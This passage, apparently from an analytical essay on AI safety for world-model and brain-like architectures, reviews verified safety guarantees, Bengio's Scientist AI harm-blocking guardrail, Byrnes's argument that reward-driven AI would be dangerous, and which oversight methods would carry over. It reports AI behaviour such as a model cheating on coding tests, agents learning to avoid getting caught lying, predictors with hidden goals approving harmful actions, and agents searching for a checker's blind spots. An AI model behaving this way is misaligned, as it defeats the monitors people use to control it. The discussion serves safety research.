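This is good evidence that a simulator can find dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the simulator misses, because the researchers report examples but not how many real hazards went undetected. The simulator has trouble with contact between small objects, and many injuries and breakages happen through contact. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere.

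Rare accidents are another problem. To be 95% confident that a robot has an accident in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes with no accident. At eight seconds each, these would take 67 hours, which is easy to run in simulation with enough computing power. But the result would apply to the real robot only if the simulator simulated rare accidents accurately.

### What a proof would cover

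Even 30,000 tests cover only the cases that someone ran. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Three components produce it:

- A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states the property the system must have.
- A verifier shows, by a proof or a weaker result such as a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

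The world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where it simplifies, it should include every future that can really happen, plus some that can't.

Take a warehouse robot that must come to a stop before a person can reach it. Suppose its sensors detect anyone within 6 metres, it takes half a second to react, and it brakes at b metres per second squared. If the robot moves at speed v and people move at no more than speed u, it is safe as long as the distance the robot covers plus the distance the person covers is at most 6 metres:

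0.5v + v²/(2b) + u(0.5 + v/b) ≤ 6

With b = 1.5 and u = 2, this holds for any speed up to 2 metres per second. A verifier could prove that the robot's software never exceeds that speed, and the proof would cover every route and moment, including situations nobody thought to test. It wouldn't cover a person behind a shelf whom the sensors miss, or a box falling off the robot, which the specification doesn't mention.

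### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build such systems under Dalrymple's leadership. One part was to create a language and platform for writing formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Another was to develop the machine learning, and in June 2025 ARIA advertised £18 million for a single team to lead the second phase of that work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

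ARIA cancelled that phase before choosing a team because it thought the leading AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop (ARIA, 2025). The programme focused on the platform instead, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of real software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents.

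This is a sensible change. The approach is strongest for software, because a programming language's rules determine what a program does, so the world model can be almost exact. Nobody has comparable rules for how people in a warehouse behave. ARIA has funded tools and research projects, but it doesn't appear to have published a guarantee for an AI system that acts in an open physical environment.

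### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's proposal would check a much wider range of actions, without requiring a proof for each one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals. It is a world model in a broader sense than Dreamer's or a JEPA's because it predicts whether statements about the world are true, including whether a proposed action will cause harm.

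*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The design rewrites most text in the training data as a record that someone said it. For example, "this chemical is harmless" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this chemical is harmless". The claim that the chemical is harmless becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that could account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

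The predictor is meant to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from the prior assumptions and the data. It should also be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the statements it gives a probability of 10% are true. Training never uses the effects of the system's answers, so it does not reward the predictor for influencing events.

The checking system divides the odds of harm if the action goes ahead by the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the action if the natural logarithm of the result exceeds a threshold α. Bengio and colleagues call this a guardrail, though it is outside the acting system's own objective. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% without the action and 1% with it. The odds rise about tenfold and the logarithm is 2.3, so with α = 1 the system blocks the action. It would allow an action that raised the risk from 50% to 70%, because the logarithm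 would be only 0.85, so the right threshold depends on how dangerous the situation already is.

#### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

A predictor with a hidden goal could approve harmful actions by underestimating their risk. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same loss before training, when their weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

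They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor has to make many coordinated mistakes, and that C is small because training never rewards those mistakes. The first argument is plausible for a long, complicated plot. The second is harder to assess. Training can favour a trait by accident, and they give no measured value of C for a real network, even though the theorem would guarantee nothing if C were a billion.

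The theorem also doesn't cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the predictor. A single underestimate of risk could let a robot injure someone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly addressed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Separating "someone said X" from "X is true" lets people ask for the predictor's own estimate rather than what a person would believe, but some of what the network represents may never appear in words.

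#### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the theorem as part of a formal safety case. That case covers a design rather than a particular system in a stated use. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues list what the data-rewriting step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

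LawZero has also published an overview of the design and an experiment in which researchers disturbed language models' internal activity for one sentence and the models could identify which one. The experiment used existing models, not Scientist AI. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's main components at scale, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI blocking harmful actions.

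### A guarantee about the model is not a guarantee about the world

All of these checks can fail if the world model is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues write that, even in theory, their filter could promise only that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The guarantee in Dalrymple's framework holds with respect to the world model, and Bengio's theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong if the data omits a hazard. If the warehouse floor is wet, the robot may hit someone at a speed that the verifier correctly proved safe for a dry floor.

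One reply is to build in pessimistic assumptions. The table applies the earlier formula to the same robot.

| Assumptions in the world model | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| People walk (2 m/s), dry floor | 2.0 m/s |
| People may run (4 m/s), dry floor | 1.1 m/s |
| People may run, and a wet floor halves the braking | 0.6 m/s |

The last robot is safe in many more situations, but it moves at less than a third of the speed. Each further possibility the model allows for makes the robot slower, and a model that allowed for everything would never let it move. A pessimistic model also protects only against the hazards that someone included in it.

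Another reply is to keep the domain narrow. A warehouse operator can fence off an area, keep the floor dry and limit what the robot carries, which makes the world more like the model. Industrial safety often works this way, and this is probably the most reliable reply, but it means giving up on a general-purpose agent.

Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. If a robot measures its braking and finds it weaker than the model assumes, it can slow down before it meets anyone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (a 2026 position paper) proposes agents that keep improving a learned model while building a simpler, symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. The proposal draws partly on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error the simplification introduces. Run-time checks work well when the mismatch shows up early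 and the system has a safe way to stop. They are less useful when the first sign of a mismatch is the accident, as with the Classic bag of M&Ms, where the filter began to intervene too late to prevent the spill.

### Beyond narrow settings

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and argues that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety, because faults can also enter through the sensors, the memory, the evaluation of outcomes, the execution of actions or later updates. For example, a check that correctly predicts a spill still fails if the classifier doesn't count the spill as a failure, or if the robot arm responds too slowly to the override.

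The successful tests avoided most of these problems by being small. Nakamura and colleagues' filter checked for one kind of failure, which people could recognise in an image, and was trained on 150 examples of it. The Veo simulations lasted eight seconds. An AI agent that writes software or manages a company's accounts can cause harm weeks later, through other people's reactions, in ways nobody has labelled. Scientist AI is meant for this kind of case, since it can assess any harm people can describe in words. But its estimates would be hard to check for the same reason that the harm is hard to foresee.

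How well a checker works also depends on the system it checks. The policy in the Skittles test was clumsy and wasn't searching for movements that the filter would misjudge. A capable agent that needs approval for its actions may try many versions until one passes, which selects for the checker's mistakes, just as a planner exploits errors in its own model. LawZero intends its predictor to watch over systems such as Claude and Gemini, so the predictor will have to withstand that kind of search.

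## Would scaling these architectures make AI safer overall?

Scaling these architectures could make AI more dangerous overall even if some of the safety claims hold. Suppose a new design halved the chance that any one system causes a serious accident, but made systems so cheap that people ran ten times as many. The expected number of accidents would be five times as high. A safer design also helps less if its systems' abilities grow faster than people can test them.

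### The case for learning from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for neuroscientists and funders, starts from the fact that people are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without getting themselves killed, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, AI developers could borrow them.

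The chapter on cognitive architectures focuses on inductive biases, the assumptions a learner starts with, such as that objects still exist when they are out of sight. These assumptions help a learner interpret limited data sensibly and give it defaults when it is uncertain. A formal description of them could also let researchers predict and prevent bad behaviour.

Nobody has written such a description beyond small demonstrations. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose recording how people behave in a wide range of tasks and training three models on the results. The first would predict what people do, the second would write readable programs that explain the behaviour, and the third would work out what those programs imply when computing power is limited.

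This plan loses part of its original advantage, because a model that learns human assumptions from data doesn't come with a formal description of them. The readable programs are supposed to provide one, but a program can reproduce someone's behaviour and still misrepresent the reasons for it.

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only selected human features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, because people also fight wars, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They also warn that some attempts to copy neural systems could increase risk.

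They prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". The chapter on cognitive architectures doesn't fit this preference well, because its goals are to build systems that are both safer and more capable and to find tasks on which people greatly outperform AI. One of its examples, the ARC puzzles, is also out of date, because language models without a brain-inspired architecture now do very well even on a later test in the series.

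### Can engineers test each part separately?

The roadmap also favours separate modules for functions such as perception, memory and decision-making. Engineers could then check each module independently, follow the information passing between them and add safety limits at the connections. This would help them find faults. If a robot hit someone, its engineers could find out whether the camera missed the person, the world model made a bad prediction or the planner failed to act on a warning.

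But modules that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose engineers test a warehouse robot's person detector on people who are standing or walking, and it detects all of them. They test the planner with a perfect list of where people are, and it never hits anyone. In use, the planner finds a shorter route behind the shelves, where people crouch to reach low boxes, and the detector misses them. Both modules work as well as they did in testing, but the planner's route takes the robot past people in a posture the detector wasn't tested on.

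To rule this out, engineers would have to state the conditions each module needs and show that the other modules maintain them. That is hard when one module searches for unusual plans. One module can also mask another's faults, as when TD-MPC2's policy compensated for a bad world model.

### Byrnes's case against

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module in 2023, has since made a broader argument that a more brain-like kind of AI would be extremely dangerous. It has four main premises, the first three of which Byrnes (2025) sets out in *Foom & Doom 1*:

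1. Human intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and the same brain design that served people on the savannah also invented farming, science and rockets.
2. A machine with a similar core would need very little computation, perhaps one gaming graphics card to train it to human level.
3. Once such a system did anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would take no more than about 30 person-years of research, and probably less than two years.
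4. Its behaviour would come from pursuing reward and not from imitating people, and nobody knows how to write a reward that would make it care about them.

If all four are right, these architectures' low data and computing requirements are a danger. The first small group to succeed might reach superintelligence before releasing a product. Tens of thousands of others could then train their own systems, and governments could not track those systems by monitoring large data centres.

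Byrnes also thinks that researchers seeking a more powerful replacement for language models often make their work sound safe with words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He believes they are mostly sincere but mistaken. He fears a model-based reinforcement learning agent, closer to MuZero than to a language model, which would have a world model and a reward that its programmers write.

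The first premise is plausible, since the brain shows that such an algorithm exists. The architectures covered so far give little support to the second. World models improve with more computation, V-JEPA 2 needed more than a million hours of video, and AXIOM learned quickly only in simple games that suited it. Byrnes bases his estimate on his view of what the brain computes and does not defend it in the post.

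He supports the third premise by comparing brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to play as well as a skilled person but little more to become superhuman. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Someone learning to run a company gets slower and much less reliable feedback.

In a comment on Byrnes's second post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new approach to arrive first, probably with language models as components. Progress would then be gradual enough for people to anticipate it. Byrnes expects a new approach to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished, which makes his premise hard to test in advance.

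His expectations for language models have been less accurate. He thought they would remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, rather than become autonomous researchers. In 2026, AI agents found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published. But his standard for general intelligence is higher. It includes founding a company and building it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, which no language model appears to have done.

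### Does the behaviour come from reward or imitation?

A language model learns in pretraining to predict human text, and then outputs what it predicts. Byrnes argues that it picks up a good deal of ordinary decency this way, because people who write kindly are seldom hiding a plan to betray someone. A reward-driven agent treats human behaviour only as information. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but it doesn't start wanting to wait its turn. If its programmers penalise lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught.

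Byrnes estimated that imitation explains 99% of what language models can do. He illustrated this with admittedly invented figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

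Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in the probability of success between the first row and the last, or 95%. But reinforcement learning supplies the rest, which makes success 300 times more likely and turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one. So even with these figures, the share due to imitation depends on how one measures it. Neither measure shows whether reinforcement learning has changed the model's goals, which matters more for safety.

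Byrnes wrote that his estimate might stop holding if developers used much more reinforcement learning, and that people should then worry more about deception by language models. Developers now use it heavily, and the OpenAI model that learned to cheat on coding tests is one example of how such training can go wrong. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) still attributed language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation. A commenter objected that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make him less certain. No public measurement appears to settle whether Byrnes is right about the leading models of 2026.

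His reply to optimists doesn't depend on the exact share. He argues that either language models will remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, or developers will make them pursue results so strongly that they lose what made them safe. The same commenter suggested a third possibility, in which a model keeps human-like goals from pretraining while reinforcement learning makes it more capable. This third possibility is the main point in dispute, and nobody knows how much reinforcement learning such goals would survive.

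Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't support relying on language models instead. It also weakens the contrast between architectures, because any system trained hard enough for results could have the problem he describes. Imitation isn't unique to language models either, since Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human players before it practised inside its world model. How strongly reward shapes a system's behaviour is probably a better guide to this risk than whether it has a world model.

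The roadmap's proposed architecture would also learn from human behaviour, so this objection applies less to it than to LeCun's design. Byrnes even shares one of the roadmap's research goals, finding the reward functions built into the brain. He thinks the genome produces compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and that AI programmers could adapt that code. He wants that problem solved before anyone builds a brain-like system capable enough to be dangerous.

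### What would happen to existing safety work?

Changing the architecture would leave some safety methods almost intact and remove the basis for others. The table shows the effects for an agent that plans in latent space and doesn't write out its reasoning.

| Safety method | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | No, because there is no text to read |
| Written rules and instructions | Only with an extra component that turns language into an objective |
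| Training on human ratings | The technique would, but perhaps not its safety benefit |
| Probes and edits to internal activity | Largely, but researchers would have to find out what the new internal activity represents |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes, with physical or simulated tasks in place of many text prompts |
| Sandboxes, access limits and human approval | Yes, because they restrict what any system can do |

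Training on ratings is the most disputed case. For language models, developers often maximise

predicted rating − β × KL(new model ‖ pretrained model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty keeps the new model close to behaviour it learned from people. Byrnes points out that an agent that starts from scratch has no such behaviour to stay close to. Its reward has to create all of its abilities, so it must optimise much harder and is more likely to find mistakes in the ratings.

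Greenblatt replies that interpretability, control and training on ratings would all transfer straightforwardly. Control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Greenblatt seems right that engineers could reuse these techniques, and probes already work on V-JEPA 2 and on a model-free Sokoban agent. But a technique can become less effective when it transfers, and Byrnes gives a specific reason to expect this for training on ratings.

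#### Systems that keep learning

Much more would need rebuilding if the new systems kept learning while people used them. Developers now usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, users occasionally object to its refusals, usually for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, and the original test result will no longer describe it.

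Possible replacements include limits on how far a system can drift before it needs retesting, logs of what it has learned, and separate, fixed components for safety behaviour. Researchers could also check after each update whether the internal features behind the system's refusals remain. None of these methods is mature, and most interpretability tools assume a fixed model.

Using one AI system to supervise another would become harder too. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that checked one of its decisions in every thousand would not understand those decisions without learning most of what the AI had learned in those months.

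These problems come from learning during use, so they would affect only some new architectures. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, doesn't learn during use, so evaluators could test it in the usual way. Language models, on the other hand, may eventually learn during use too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards their inability to learn continually as a major bottleneck. Byrnes's *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that imitation alone cannot provide this ability, but leaves open whether developers could add it by repeatedly retraining a model on new data.

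### Would a hybrid combine the strengths?

A hybrid of a language model and a world model can have the strengths of both, depending on which part chooses the action. The roadmap proposes a hybrid, a programming language for cognitive models that can call language models.

In the safer arrangement, a language model writes a few plans and its reasons for them, a world model predicts their results, and a separate check rejects any plan with too much predicted harm. People can read the reasons and compare them with the forecasts. The search is also small. If, as before, one plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks safe and scores well, the chance of getting at least one such plan is 0.05% with five independent plans, compared with about 55% for a planner that tries 8,000.

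If the language model only translates an instruction into a goal, and a planner then searches in latent space, most of these benefits disappear. People can read the instruction but not the reasons for the plan. The translation adds another source of error, as in Strohm and colleagues' pushing task.

Reinforcement learning can undermine even the safer arrangement. If developers reward the language model whenever the world model predicts success, the language model may learn to write plans that exploit the world model's mistakes. Limiting it to five plans at a time would then give false reassurance, because the search would already have happened over millions of training attempts, and its written reasons might not mention the mistakes it exploits. Training on real results and keeping the checker out of the reward would reduce this risk, but a model could still learn from repeated rejections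 which plans get through.

The Schema harness used for ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of the problem because it checks its world model, which is a written program, against what has happened. This works well for a puzzle with exact rules and harmless mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how well the approach would work for a robot near people.

### What would count as evidence against each side?

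Mineault and colleagues state a preference that implies a test for when to abandon the approach, though they don't set one out themselves. By their standard, a larger cognitive architecture would fail if it became much more capable without becoming more robust, better at following instructions or easier to verify. A fair test would compare it with a language model of similar ability, since a weak system can look safe because it can do very little.

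Byrnes says he could be wrong about language models and expects to find out fairly soon. He has proposed a test in which millions of AI systems are sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data, to see whether they build up new science and technology as human civilisation did. He expects language models in their current form to fail. If they passed, he would be wrong about what they can do, but not necessarily about the danger, because he expects any system that passed to be pursuing results ruthlessly by then. A system that passed and still cared about people would be stronger evidence against him.

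His claim about speed would be wrong if a brain-like system did impressive work that language models couldn't, but hundreds of person-years of further research then failed to produce superintelligence. If he is right, most of the warning signs would appear in the last two years before superintelligence, so he wants researchers to work on the reward problem while brain-like systems still look irrelevant.
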